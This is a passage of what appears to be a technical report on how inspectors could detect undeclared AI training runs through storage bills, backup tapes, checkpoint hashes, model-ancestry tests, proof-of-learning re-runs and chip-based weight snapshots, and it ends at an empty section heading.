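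The shortage helps an inspector in one way, because a few suppliers now hold detailed contracts reaching years ahead. 鲍 reports that Seagate's contracts already fix the drive types and prices for 2027 deliveries. With access to such contracts, an inspector could see large planned deliveries well before the equipment arrives. Small purchases would still go unnoticed. The hidden run's 410 TB equals about 16 seconds of shipments at Seagate's rate in the third quarter of 2026, when it shipped 198 exabytes of nearline drives to data centers.

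Many of these drives go to cloud companies that rent out storage. A lab that rents has bills for the inspector to examine instead of drive purchases.

### Rented storage

Cloud providers charge for object storage by the amount stored and how long it is kept. They repeatedly measure how many bytes each account holds and add up the results, so a terabyte kept for ten hours counts the same as ten terabytes kept for one hour. They multiply the total by a price and usually add charges for each request to save or fetch a file and for data sent out of their network. Amazon's detailed usage reports can break this down by day and by bucket (a named container for files).

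A lab can't easily edit a storage provider's billing records, because the meters run on the provider's machines and the lab receives only a copy. The provider also needs these records to get paid. To hide a month of storage, a lab would have to change the provider's usage data, the invoice, the payment and both companies' accounts, but it controls only its own records. Bills obtained directly from the provider are therefore much stronger evidence than bills obtained from the lab.

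Bills can also include charges for data that the lab has since deleted. If a run of the large K2-Horizon model always kept its ten newest full checkpoints in rented storage, they would add about 45 TB to the metered amount on every day of the run, even though each file might exist for only a day or so. Request counts also reflect deleted checkpoints. If the software uploaded each checkpoint in 512 MB pieces, one save would take about 9,000 requests, and the run's 1,800 saves would take about 16 million.

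Billing records could show how long the K2 Team kept the copies it sent to Amazon's cloud storage. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, close to common list prices, storing the 90 milestones as full checkpoints would cost $8,200 a month, and storing all 8.2 petabytes of saves would cost $164,000. The invoice would show which of the two the team was paying for.

The bill's breakdown by bucket is more useful than its total, which has the same weakness as the total in the inspector's ledger. A bucket that grows by 4.55 TB at regular intervals and never shrinks looks very much like a series of milestone checkpoints, and the inspector can ask which declared job it belongs to.

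Bills have three other limits. They record the size of the data but not its contents, so a bucket of video and a bucket of checkpoints may cost the same. They cover only the accounts the inspector knows about, and a subsidiary or contractor may hold others. Some labs also rent whole clusters for a fixed fee, and their bills show how much storage they reserved but not how much they used. For those clusters, the inspector would need telemetry from the storage system, which a third company such as VAST may hold.

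The bills lose most of their value when the lab and the cloud provider are the same company. Google trains its models on its own infrastructure, so it would produce both sides of any internal bill. An inspector would have to rely on drive makers' shipping records, which can reveal an undeclared storage system but not an undeclared training run.

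## What can backups and tape archives show that live storage cannot?

If a lab's backups included checkpoints, they may still contain files from a training run after the lab deletes them from its main storage. Companies copy their data on a schedule to protect it against failures, and they often keep the copies longer than the originals.

### Snapshots, replicas, backups and archives

People use these words loosely, so an inspector should ask what happens to each copy when someone deletes the original.

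| Copy | What it is | After someone deletes the original |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A frozen view of a file system at one moment, on the same equipment | The file stays readable until the snapshot expires, often within days or weeks |
| Replica | A second copy on other equipment, which software keeps in step with the first | The replica usually disappears too, unless the software ignores deletions |
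| Backup | A separate copy, made on a schedule, for restoring lost files | The copy stays until the company reuses the tape or disk |
| Archive | Data that the company wants to keep for years but rarely uses | The archived copy stays, and may be the only one |

Snapshots take up space only when files change or are deleted, because the storage system must then keep the old data. Suppose a run the size of Solar Open keeps its ten newest full checkpoints, about 13 TB, and the system takes daily snapshots and keeps each for a week. The run replaces all ten checkpoints in about 22 hours, so the seven snapshots would contain some 70 different checkpoints, or about 90 TB. A list of the visible files would show only 13 TB. An inspector who compared that list with the space in use would notice the difference and could open the snapshots to find the cause. Saving this space is also an ordinary reason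 for a storage team to turn off snapshots for checkpoint folders.

### What a backup schedule catches

A sex discrimination lawsuit against the bank UBS produced an unusually detailed public description of a company's backups. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, sued the bank and wanted emails her colleagues had deleted. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, the federal judge, Scheindlin (2003), explained that UBS copied its email servers to tape every night, every Friday, and on the last business day of each month. It kept the nightly tapes for 20 working days, the weekly tapes for a year and the monthly tapes for three years, and then reused them.

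Suppose a lab backed up all its storage on this schedule while it ran a 55-day job like Solar Open, again keeping only the ten newest checkpoints. Each backup would copy the ten then on disk. The nightly tapes would catch most of the run's saves, but the lab would reuse those tapes within a month or so. The weekly tapes would hold 70 or 80 checkpoints for up to a year, and the monthly tapes 10 or 20 for up to three years, even if the live disks held none. If the lab started and finished a shorter run and deleted its files between two month-ends, the monthly tapes would hold nothing from it.

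UBS had a second system that closed this kind of gap for some of its email. Whenever certain traders exchanged email with someone outside the bank, the system wrote a copy to an optical disk that nobody could erase or rewrite, so the copy survived even if a trader deleted the message immediately. But the system didn't cover internal email, where most of Zubulake's evidence was. Similar write-once protection exists for tape, and for cloud storage, where a customer can set a lock that blocks deletion until a certain date.

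Minimum storage periods in the cloud are weaker than such locks. Amazon's archive classes, for example, have minimums of 90 or 180 days, but these are billing rules. A customer can delete a file early and pay for the remaining days, so the bill may include a charge for data that no longer exists.

Backup software also keeps a catalog, an index of which files it copied, when, and to which tape. At UBS, the manager in charge of email used these catalogs to work out that the messages Zubulake wanted were on 94 tapes, without restoring any of them. A catalog of a lab's backups would list the names, sizes and dates of checkpoint files, including files no longer on the live disks. Entries usually expire when the tape does, so the catalog generally goes back no further than the tapes.

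### How many checkpoints fit on a tape?

Most large tape archives use the LTO format. The newest cartridges hold 40 TB (StorageNewsletter, *LTO Program Announces New 40TB LTO-10 Tape Cartridge Specifications*, 2025), and Fujifilm began shipping its version in January 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Fujifilm to begin shipping 40TB Ultrium tape cartridges in January 2026*). The makers also advertise 100 TB per cartridge, but that assumes the data will compress to two-fifths of its size, which is unlikely for trained weights.

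| What goes on the tape | Size of each | Number on one 40 TB cartridge |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint, Solar Open | 1.23–1.30 TB | 30 to 32 |
| Full checkpoint, K2-Horizon 375B | 4.55 TB | 8 |
| Full checkpoint, one trillion parameters | 12–16 TB | 2 or 3 |
| 16-bit weights only, K2-Horizon 375B | 0.76 TB | 52 |

The hidden run in the earlier examples kept 90 milestone checkpoints, totaling 410 TB. These would fit on eleven tape cartridges, or on two if only the weights were kept. All of the run's roughly 1,800 saves would need about 205 cartridges. Manufacturers shipped 176.5 exabytes of LTO capacity in 2024, so, as with hard drives, a purchase that small would not show up in sales figures.

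### Do labs back up their checkpoints?

Few AI developers publish what they back up. *K2-Horizon* still gives the most specific account, describing scheduled uploads to Amazon's cloud storage that protected checkpoints against a failure of the cluster's file system. If the uploads ran too infrequently, rotation may have deleted some checkpoints before they were copied.

Supercomputing centers generally don't back up scratch space, the file system where running jobs save their output. They delete files that nobody has used for some weeks and expect users to move anything worth keeping to an archive. Scratch data is large and changes quickly, and a user who loses it can usually run the job again.

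A lab has little reason to pay for a second copy of a full checkpoint that rotation will soon delete. It has more reason to back up milestones, because replacing a lost one would mean repeating part of the training. The final weights are the product of the whole run, so a lab is unlikely to keep only one copy. An inspector should therefore expect to find final weights and milestones in backups more often than rotating full checkpoints. This makes backups somewhat weaker evidence of training, because a weights-only file may be a downloaded open model.

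Backups may still contain more than a project's staff intended to keep. At UBS, staff scheduled the backups and loaded the tapes, and the software copied whatever was on the servers. The employees who deleted emails had no control over the backups. A lab's backups could capture a research group's files in the same way, if the group worked on a file system that the company backs up by default. But email was more likely to be backed up than checkpoints would be, because it takes up little space and securities regulations required UBS to preserve it. Checkpoints are big enough for a storage team to notice, and the team could exclude the folder simply to save money.

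### Records that survived on tape

UBS at first gave Zubulake about 100 pages of emails and insisted that this was everything, although it had not searched the tapes. It estimated that restoring them would cost about $175,000, before lawyers' fees. Scheindlin ordered UBS to restore five tapes as a test, and let Zubulake choose them. Zubulake picked those of Matthew Chapin, the supervisor at the centre of the complaint, for May to September 2001. She filed her official discrimination complaint that August, and UBS fired her shortly after the period ended.

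The five tapes contained 8,344 emails, or 6,203 without duplicates, Scheindlin reported in a later opinion that July. A search for Zubulake's name and initials found 1,541, and UBS handed over about 600 that it judged relevant, on 853 pages. In one, Chapin suggested to another employee how to word a complaint about Zubulake. Chapin had deleted that email, and it existed only on tape. At a deposition before the restoration, Chapin had denied asking for the complaint.

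By then UBS had reduced its count of relevant tapes from 94 to 77. Restoring and searching five of them had cost $11,524.63, or about $2,305 each, so the remaining 72 would cost about $166,000. Scheindlin made UBS pay three quarters of that and Zubulake one quarter. Zubulake had to contribute partly because none of the emails found so far was direct evidence of sex discrimination.

The second case began in June 2014, when the IRS told Congress that it had lost emails of Lois Lerner, a former official. Congress was investigating her unit's treatment of conservative groups applying for tax-exempt status. The IRS blamed a 2011 hard drive crash. J. Russell George, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, looked for other copies, and his account appears in the House Oversight Committee's hearing record, *IRS* (2015). The investigators interviewed more than 118 witnesses, processed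 more than 20 terabytes of data, and recovered over 1,000 emails that the IRS had not handed over. The committee's chairman said they had found backup tapes within about two weeks, in a place where nobody from the IRS had asked for them.

The estimate of new emails fell from 80,000 to 32,000, then to 6,400, and finally to a little over 1,000, as investigators removed duplicates and messages that Congress already had. The new emails added nothing of substance to the investigation. An inspector who restores a lab's backups would have to deal with duplicates on a larger scale, because one milestone checkpoint may be on 30 monthly tapes. Comparing hashes would let the inspector remove them before reporting a count.

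IRS staff also erased 422 tapes in March 2014 that had probably held up to 24,000 of Lerner's emails, according to the House Oversight Committee's summary of the hearing. Congress had already subpoenaed the emails. The inspector general's deputy, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *IRS permanently destroyed up to 24,000 Lerner emails after subpoena*, said the agency had made no effort to find and preserve the tapes. But the investigators concluded that the staff had erased them by mistake, Ohlemacher reported for the Associated Press.

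In the third case, the company's own list of tapes was incomplete. A holding company sued the bank Morgan Stanley for fraud over the sale of its shares in Coleman, the maker of camping equipment. In April 2004, a Florida court ordered the bank to search the oldest full backup tape for each employee involved in the deal, and to certify that it had done so. *Judge Maass Grants Adverse Inference Instruction in Coleman v. Morgan Stanley*, by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that the bank handed over 1,300 pages and certified in June that its search was complete, although a manager's team had already learned of 1,423 unprocessed tapes in Brooklyn. The court heard about the problem only in November, and the bank produced another 8,000 pages a day later.

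The judge called some of the bank's failures deliberate and put the burden on it to prove that it had not known about the fraud. Later that month the court entered a partial default judgment, according to Mondaq's *Florida Court Imposes Severe Sanctions Upon Party for Discovery Abuses*. In effect, the bank lost part of the case because of how it had handled its tapes. Coleman's owner won $1.58 billion, but an appeals court reversed the award in 2007 because the owner had not proved its losses. The appeals court did not rule on whether the penalties for the tapes had been proper, according to *$1.58 Billion Judgment Against Morgan Stanley Reversed* (2007).

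### When a missing backup means something

An inspector learns little from finding no trace of a run in a lab's backups if the lab never backed up its checkpoints. The absence means more if the backups covered the folders in question, the tapes from those dates should still exist, and other files from the same dates are on them. Even then, it could still mean that there was no run. Missing tapes are more suspicious. If a lab has every monthly tape for three years except those for March and April, the inspector should ask what happened to them.

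Courts have a test for gaps in a tape archive. By October 2003, UBS had found that six monthly tapes and part of a seventh were missing. Zubulake asked for an adverse inference instruction, which tells jurors they may assume the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Judge Scheindlin required proof that UBS had a duty to keep the tapes, that it was at fault for losing them, and that their contents would have supported Zubulake's claims.

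UBS met the first two conditions, but Scheindlin refused the instruction because nothing suggested that the lost emails were worse for the bank than the recovered ones. Each monthly tape was a complete copy, so the September tape held most of what had been on one employee's missing August tape. Scheindlin also held that companies may normally keep reusing disaster-recovery tapes, even when they expect a lawsuit. But they must preserve tapes that they can identify as holding key people's files if those files exist nowhere else.

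The Southern District of New York's 2004 opinion on the same case reached a different result because more evidence had appeared. Scheindlin found that UBS employees had deliberately deleted relevant emails after the bank's lawyers told them not to. Some of the emails had survived on tape or in other employees' files, and these were damaging to UBS. At least one was permanently lost, and Zubulake knew of it only because other emails referred to it. Scheindlin granted the instruction this time because the recovered emails gave a good idea of what the reused tapes had held.

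With small changes, this test would work for checkpoints. A lab that reuses its tapes on a published schedule has done nothing wrong unless a retention rule required it to stop. If it breaks such a rule, the inspector should look at what survives from the same weeks. Unexplained GPU use, or a log entry for a checkpoint nobody can produce, would make the missing tapes count heavily against the lab. Without such evidence, the tapes may have been erased by accident, as happened in the IRS case despite a subpoena.

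The backup software's settings are also worth checking because they list the folders it skips. A rule that has excluded all checkpoint folders for years probably exists to save money. A recent exclusion for a single folder that no declared job used needs an explanation.

### Inspecting an archive

The inspector would first compare the catalog with the declared job records, just as they would a list of live model files. This takes little time and reveals none of the files' contents.

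The lab produces the catalog, however, so the inspector also needs to count the tapes. Cartridges normally carry barcodes. A robotic tape library can scan the ones it holds, but someone has to check the shelves and storage rooms by hand. Any cartridge missing from the catalog should be read first, as Morgan Stanley's 1,423 tapes should have been. The inspector should do the count before relying on any sample, because a sample drawn from the catalog cannot include a tape the catalog omits.

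Next the inspector would read some of the tapes to see whether their contents match the catalog. Suppose a lab has 2,000 full cartridges and eleven of them hold the hidden run's milestones under false names. By the IAEA's sampling formula, the inspector would have to read about 378 randomly chosen cartridges to have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the eleven. If the backup software had instead written each milestone to a different cartridge during the run, 90 cartridges would hold milestones, and a sample of 51 would be enough for the same chance.

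Current drives read about 400 MB per second, so a full 40 TB cartridge takes almost 28 hours. With twenty drives, the sample of 378 would take about three weeks and the sample of 51 about three days. The lab may need the same drives for its own backups, so an inspector is unlikely to get twenty of them for three weeks without a good reason.

A targeted sample is much quicker. Zubulake chose one person's tapes from the five months that mattered most. An inspector could likewise start with tapes from weeks in which chip accounting shows GPU use that the declared jobs don't explain. But a targeted sample is weak evidence about the rest of the archive. Scheindlin presumed that the 68 emails Zubulake considered most important were reasonably representative of all 77 tapes, but Zubulake had picked the most promising tapes, so the others may well have held less. Even if a targeted sample of a lab's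 tapes shows no sign of undeclared training, the inspector should read a few more at random.

Restoring a single checkpoint is fast once the catalog shows where it is. At the speed above, 4.55 TB takes a little over three hours, and the inspector may need only the file headers. Older tapes can cause delays because LTO-10 drives can't read earlier generations (MagStor, *LTO-10 has been shipping since January*, 2026). The inspector would need a working drive of the right generation and a copy of the software that wrote the tape. UBS needed about five days to restore each tape with its own staff.

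Encryption can make all of this impossible. LTO-10 drives can encrypt data as they write it, according to IBM, and a company usually stores the keys on a separate system. Without the key, an inspector can see roughly how much data a tape holds but can't tell a checkpoint from a customer database. If a lab loses or deletes a key, every tape that depends on it becomes unreadable. A rule that requires a lab to keep its tapes should also require it to keep the keys, and the inspector should test both by decrypting a few tapes on the first visit. In 2004 Scheindlin suggested that lawyers might take physical possession of important backup tapes when there are only a few. An inspector could instead seal the tapes and leave them with the lab.

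Backups also raise more serious confidentiality problems than live checkpoint folders, since one tape may contain users' conversations, staff email and unreleased models. In the Zubulake test restoration, review by lawyers and paralegals cost UBS almost $7,500, about two thirds as much as restoring and searching the tapes. They withheld 25 of 625 relevant documents as privileged. An inspector looking for checkpoints can avoid most of that work, because a program can recognise model files without anyone reading the other data. The lab's staff could restore the tapes on a computer with no network connection while the inspector watches. The program would print only file sizes, dates, hashes, and tensor names and shapes. Both sides would have to check the program beforehand, and the lab could wipe the computer afterwards.

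## Does a checkpoint found on disk belong to a declared run?

If an inspector finds a folder of model weights that matches nothing in the declared job records, the folder could hold any of five things.

| What the file is | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A declared run's checkpoint | A save that someone moved or renamed | Its hash, or a re-run of the declared training |
| A derivative of a declared model | A 16-bit copy for evaluation, or a fine-tune (a version with some further training) | Repeating the conversion, or an ancestry test |
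| An outside model | A downloaded open model, or a fine-tune of one | The publisher's hash, or an ancestry test |
| An undeclared run's checkpoint | The hidden run of the earlier examples | Ruling out the other four |
| Something unreadable | An encrypted file | The lab's key or software |

No test directly identifies an undeclared run, so any mistake in ruling out the alternatives can lead to a false accusation. The categories also overlap, since a fine-tune of a declared model is evidence of undeclared training if nobody declared the fine-tuning.

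An unfamiliar checkpoint is weak evidence of undeclared training on its own, because AI labs hold many models trained elsewhere. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. It also cites a finding that more than 60 percent of models there name no parent model.

Even a folder with optimizer state can be an innocent download. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model from Gensyn, a company that published a checkpoint for every 100 training steps and a tool for replaying any step. Replaying a step requires the optimizer state, so the published checkpoints presumably include it.

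### Hashes and headers

The easiest test is to compute the file's hash and look it up in a list of declared checkpoints and a list of public releases. A match means the file is identical to the listed one.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a method that would suit a register of declared checkpoints. For each model file, the developer signs a statement containing the file's hash, the datasets and their versions, the code version, the settings, the chip type, and the run's start and end times. The hash ties the statement to that file, but the signature only proves who made the claims, not that they are true. A lab could register a hidden run's checkpoint under a declared run's name, and the file would pass. It could also add an entry after an inspector had found the file, unless it had to send each hash to the inspector when it saved the file.

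Files from a declared run will often fail the hash test. Rounding weights from 32 to 16 bits changes nearly every byte, and splitting the same weights into a different number of files gives each file a new hash. The inspector can often repeat the conversion on the declared checkpoint and compare the result with the found file, tensor by tensor. This also works for an averaged checkpoint like the one the K2 Team made at the end of pretraining. The method fails if checkpoint rotation has already deleted the originals.

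Next, the inspector would read the file's header, which gives the tensor shapes and often the step number. If no declared run trained a model with those shapes, the file wasn't saved directly from a declared run, though it may be an outside model. If the shapes match, the step number and date should also fit the declared schedule. Matching shapes are weak evidence because many models share a design. For example, the 21 public models studied in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) all have the same 7-billion-parameter architecture but came from six separate base models.

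### Do two models share an ancestor?

Zhu and colleagues' test relies on a lasting trace of the random values a model has when training starts. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small parts that each respond to some pattern in the input. Their order has no effect on what the model computes, and ordinary training doesn't rearrange them. Unit 17 in a model therefore still resembles unit 17 in a fine-tune of that model, but it has no particular counterpart in a model that started from different random values.

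The test has four steps:

1. Take the same weight matrix from the same layer of both models. Each row belongs to one hidden unit.
2. Compare every row of the first matrix with every row of the second, and find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using the rank correlation r = 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the distance between the positions of two paired units. Related models give an r near 1, and independent models give one near 0.
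4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of so high a correlation if the models were independent, and combine the p-values of all layers.

Large layers make the test very sensitive. With 10,000 hidden units, a correlation of only 0.1 in a single layer would occur by chance less than once in 10²² tries.

The 21 models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the test identified all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. The p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to represent, whereas those for Llama 2 and unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88 in the published examples.

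This gap matters when an inspector makes many comparisons. Comparing 1,000 folders with 37 public models requires 37,000 tests, and a threshold of 5 percent would produce about 1,850 false matches. A threshold of one in a billion would produce practically none and still detect models as closely related as those in the study.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the same architecture and data but different starting values and data order. An inspector would face this case if a lab secretly repeated a declared run. The tests correctly found no significant link between the two models in most cases. Only one of the sixteen p-values, 0.027, was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

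A checkpoint can test as "related" to a declared run and still come from a hidden one, because the hidden run may have continued from a declared checkpoint or started from the same random values. The test also doesn't show which model came first, so the inspector has to rely on dates and step counters for that. Distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs, produces an independent model by this definition. That is the right result for an inspector, since distillation is a separate training run that the lab should have declared.

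The simple test also fails if one model's hidden units have been reordered, which doesn't change the model's behavior. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that pairs one model's units with the other's twice, using two different sets of internal values, and checks whether the pairings agree. Reordering the units changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. The second test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 independent pairs looked like proper p-values. It still detected the relationship when the team replaced one layer at a time with a newly trained one.

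### Screening for outside models

Labs probably hold far more outside models than unexplained ones, so an inspector needs a fast way to recognise the outside models. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares a model with 37 well-known base models. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 GB, always sampling the same positions in each matrix so that the samples are comparable. It combines four measures of similarity into one probability. One scan takes about two minutes, so scanning 1,000 such models would take about a day and a half.

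Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose developers had documented the parents. It identified the right parent every time, with probabilities of 0.94 or higher. The threshold for reporting a match is 0.90, and none of 107 unrelated pairs scored above 0.66. With so few pairs tested, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3 percent.

The threshold is high because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation of copying the worst possible mistake. An inspector should worry more about missed matches, because a match with a public model clears the lab, while a missed match makes an ordinary download look like a secret run. SOLAR-10.7B is a Mistral model that its developers extended from 32 layers to 48, and modelDNA reported no match because the layer counts differ. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which proposes another fingerprint computed from the weights, also warns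 that existing methods can fail to distinguish models in many such cases. An inspector should treat "no match" as a reason to ask the lab where the model came from, and never as a finding that the lab trained it in secret.

A single similarity score is hard to interpret on its own. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain layer statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days until someone compared it with scores for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. No neutral party could repeat the analysis. An inspector would need the same kind of baseline, preferably including models that the lab trained separately on similar data, since these are the most likely to look alike.

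All these tests need the weights. The evidence is much weaker if a lab lets the inspector send questions to a model but not open the file. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) measured the first word, or piece of a word, that 165 models produced in response to short prompts. The method identified a model's family correctly 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent for guessing. When it checked whether a model was the one advertised, it wrongly accepted 7.3 percent of the models that were not and wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of those that were.

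### Re-running part of the declared training

Suppose the lab says the file is step 120,000 of a declared run, but the hash register has no entry for it. The inspector can test the claim by starting from an earlier registered checkpoint, training on the declared data up to step 120,000, and comparing the result with the file.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of test, called proof of learning, in 2021 so that developers could prove they own a model. The developer keeps the training settings, the data in the order it was used, and a checkpoint every k steps. The checker picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_(i+k), and trains from W_i to get W′_(i+k). The pair passes if the distance between W_(i+k) and W′_(i+k) is below a tolerance ε. The tolerance is needed because chips do arithmetic in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding, so two runs of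 the same steps drift apart. Other researchers soon found ways to fake records that passed the original test.

The compute needed to check a file by re-running training depends on how many checkpoints survive. The large K2-Horizon model used about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per step. On chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and assuming 40 percent utilisation, re-running the 250 steps between two ordinary saves would take about 830 GPU-hours. But rotation normally leaves only the milestones, which are 5,000 steps apart. Re-running one of those intervals would take about 16,500 GPU-hours, or 1.1 percent of the pretraining run. If the milestones contain only weights, the inspector can't restart training properly, because the optimizer state is missing. A lab that deletes checkpoints to save space therefore makes it harder to prove that an odd file came from a declared run.

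Re-running a sample of segments can also miss a false record made of pieces from different runs, because such a record is wrong only where the pieces join. K2-Horizon's 90 milestones form 89 neighbouring pairs, so an inspector who re-ran five of them would have a 6 percent chance of including a single join. Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that take little compute and cover every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Another test is to check each checkpoint on the latest batches in the declared order, where it should do unusually well because training temporarily improves a model's performance on data it has just seen. They warn that researchers have tested these methods only in a few experiments.

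### Shavit's design

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first full design for catching undeclared training by its weights. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs, so the chips themselves would record each run in a way that the lab couldn't leave out.

1. **On the chip.** A large model is spread over many chips, each of which holds a piece of the weights called a shard. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work, copies the shard to the lab's storage and computes its hash. The hash stays in protected memory on the chip, or the chip signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. The moments have to be random because a lab that knew them could put other weights in memory just beforehand.
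2. **In the data center.** For every run, the lab keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and intermediate checkpoints with optimizer state.
3. **At the inspection.** The inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. **The explanation.** For each hash, the lab has to produce the shard and a transcript of the training that led to it. The inspector re-runs parts of the transcript to check that it is genuine, and then checks whether the run obeyed the rules.

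In Shavit's design, the inspector starts from a hash and the lab has to supply the files, whereas with ordinary storage evidence the inspector has to find a file before asking where it came from. A hidden run leaves hashes for which the lab has no acceptable transcript, even if the lab deleted every checkpoint.

The inspector needs to examine only a fraction of the chips. Suppose a share q of a lab's chips took part in a hidden run lasting T days, and each chip records f snapshots a day on average. The probability that a given chip recorded at least one during the run is 1 − e^(−fT). To find at least one such chip with probability p, the inspector has to sample

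s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days, so a chip that worked on a 30-day run has a 95 percent chance of holding one. Training a model like the large K2-Horizon in 30 days would take about 830 of the chips Shavit considers, if they ran at full speed. The inspector would have to check about 290 chips from a stock of 100,000 for a 90 percent chance of finding one with a snapshot. Real runs use chips less efficiently, so they need more chips and are easier to detect.

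For larger runs, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could catch a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with ten million chips. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

A snapshot would rarely match a checkpoint on disk directly. K2-Horizon saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, so only about one snapshot in 250 would fall on a saved step. To connect a snapshot to a checkpoint, the inspector would train from the last checkpoint before the snapshot up to the snapshot's step, then compare the relevant part of the weights with the stored shard.

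### What Shavit's design still needs

The transcript check is the least developed part. Proof of learning assumed a cheat who had only the finished model. A lab hiding a run knows exactly how it trained the model, and may be willing to spend as much computing on a false transcript as on the run. Shavit left a provably secure test to later research and suggested some partial defences. Labs could be required to generate their starting weights from a short seed with a public method, so they couldn't pass off a trained model as a random starting point. They could also be required to record a hash of the settings and data order on the chips before training starts, when nobody knows what the snapshots will contain. The second rule doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run.

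The design also needs equipment and institutions that inspectors don't have:

- Chips must log their weights, with firmware that the owner can't replace unnoticed. In 2023, hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features.
- Inspectors need a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory. Otherwise a lab could train on chips that nobody samples.
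- The lab and the inspector need a cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection, so that the inspector can check transcripts without taking away data or weights. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order."
- Someone has to decide which chips are exempt. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell that from training.

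Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that people would probably still be able to get around chip-based checks until there was substantial further research. One alternative is to put the monitoring in a separate processor next to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes such a processor, which would issue receipts for the work the chip does and combine them into summaries that reveal little else. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in under two years and then added to existing chips.

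### Proof that the lab produces during training

In two projects from September 2026, the lab's own software records evidence during training, so no new chips are needed. These projects would make it much easier to match a stray checkpoint to a declared run.

Donaghy and colleagues removed the rounding differences that force other methods to use a tolerance. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every type of chip, so a re-run gives identical bits, and the run publishes a hash for every step. An inspector could hash a checkpoint said to be from step 40,000 and compare the result with the published hash. Anyone who doubts a hash can replay the step on different hardware, including an ordinary computer.

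The method slows training. Training the 1.61-billion-parameter model took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. Judging by the published speeds, the software was about five times slower than standard training software without the hashes and 6.7 times slower with them. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by doing it on the GPU. Even a twofold slowdown would be hard to impose on a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run.

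The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) gives less certainty but needs much less computation. At every update, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions to make a compact fingerprint of the weights, and adds it to a signed chain. It also replays about 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random, to check that they followed the declared method. An undeclared change must either show up in the fingerprint or alter a great many weights, which a replay would catch. If 300 updates were false and only the replays could reveal them, the replays would miss them all about 5 percent of the time. The chain also lets an inspector link a checkpoint to the update that produced it.

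The slowdown was at most 19 percent in their main tests, which went up to 2 billion parameters on two GPUs. The large K2-Horizon model is almost 190 times bigger. The weakest point for an inspector is Liu and Sharma's assumption that a lab can't alter or imitate the recording program, even though the program runs on a computer the lab controls. They protect the program by scrambling its code. The assumption may be reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models they built the system for, but a lab with a government behind it would be a much harder test.

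Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for that assumption. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a computation was correct without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that existing systems can prove each training step and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. The obstacle is computing time. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, each of the 450,000 updates in the large K2-Horizon model's run would take around ten hours.

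Proving something about the finished checkpoint takes far less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the lab first commits to a fixed set of weights, the inspector chooses test text, and the lab proves how well those weights perform on it. The proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. An inspector could use it to check that a checkpoint performs as the lab says without seeing the weights. But the proof doesn't show how the lab trained the model, so a checkpoint from a hidden run could also pass.

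## What evidence is left after checkpoints are deleted?

All the tests in the previous section need a checkpoint, but most checkpoints have been deleted by the time an inspector arrives. Routine rotation would have removed about 95 percent of the roughly 1,800 saves in the large K2-Horizon run. A missing checkpoint is therefore a sign of concealment only if it was covered by a retention rule, which requires a lab to keep specified files for a specified time. Without such a rule, the inspector has to rely on whatever evidence remains after deletion.

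| Trace | What it can show | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage telemetry | Name, size, date and machine for each write and deletion | The lab, or its storage supplier |
| Counters inside the drives | Total data written to each drive | The drive's built-in software, though the lab owns the drive |
| Leftover data in freed space | Fragments of the files | The lab |
| Cloud provider's records | Data stored each day, number of uploads | The provider |
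| Backups | Whole old checkpoints, if the schedule caught them | The lab or a contractor |

Telemetry is the most useful of these, because the entries for a deleted file contain nearly everything a file listing would have shown. A complete log of the K2-Horizon run would contain about 1,800 groups of writes and 1,700 groups of deletions. But storage teams routinely delete old logs, so an inspector needs a record from outside the logging system to check whether the log is complete.

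### Counters inside the drives

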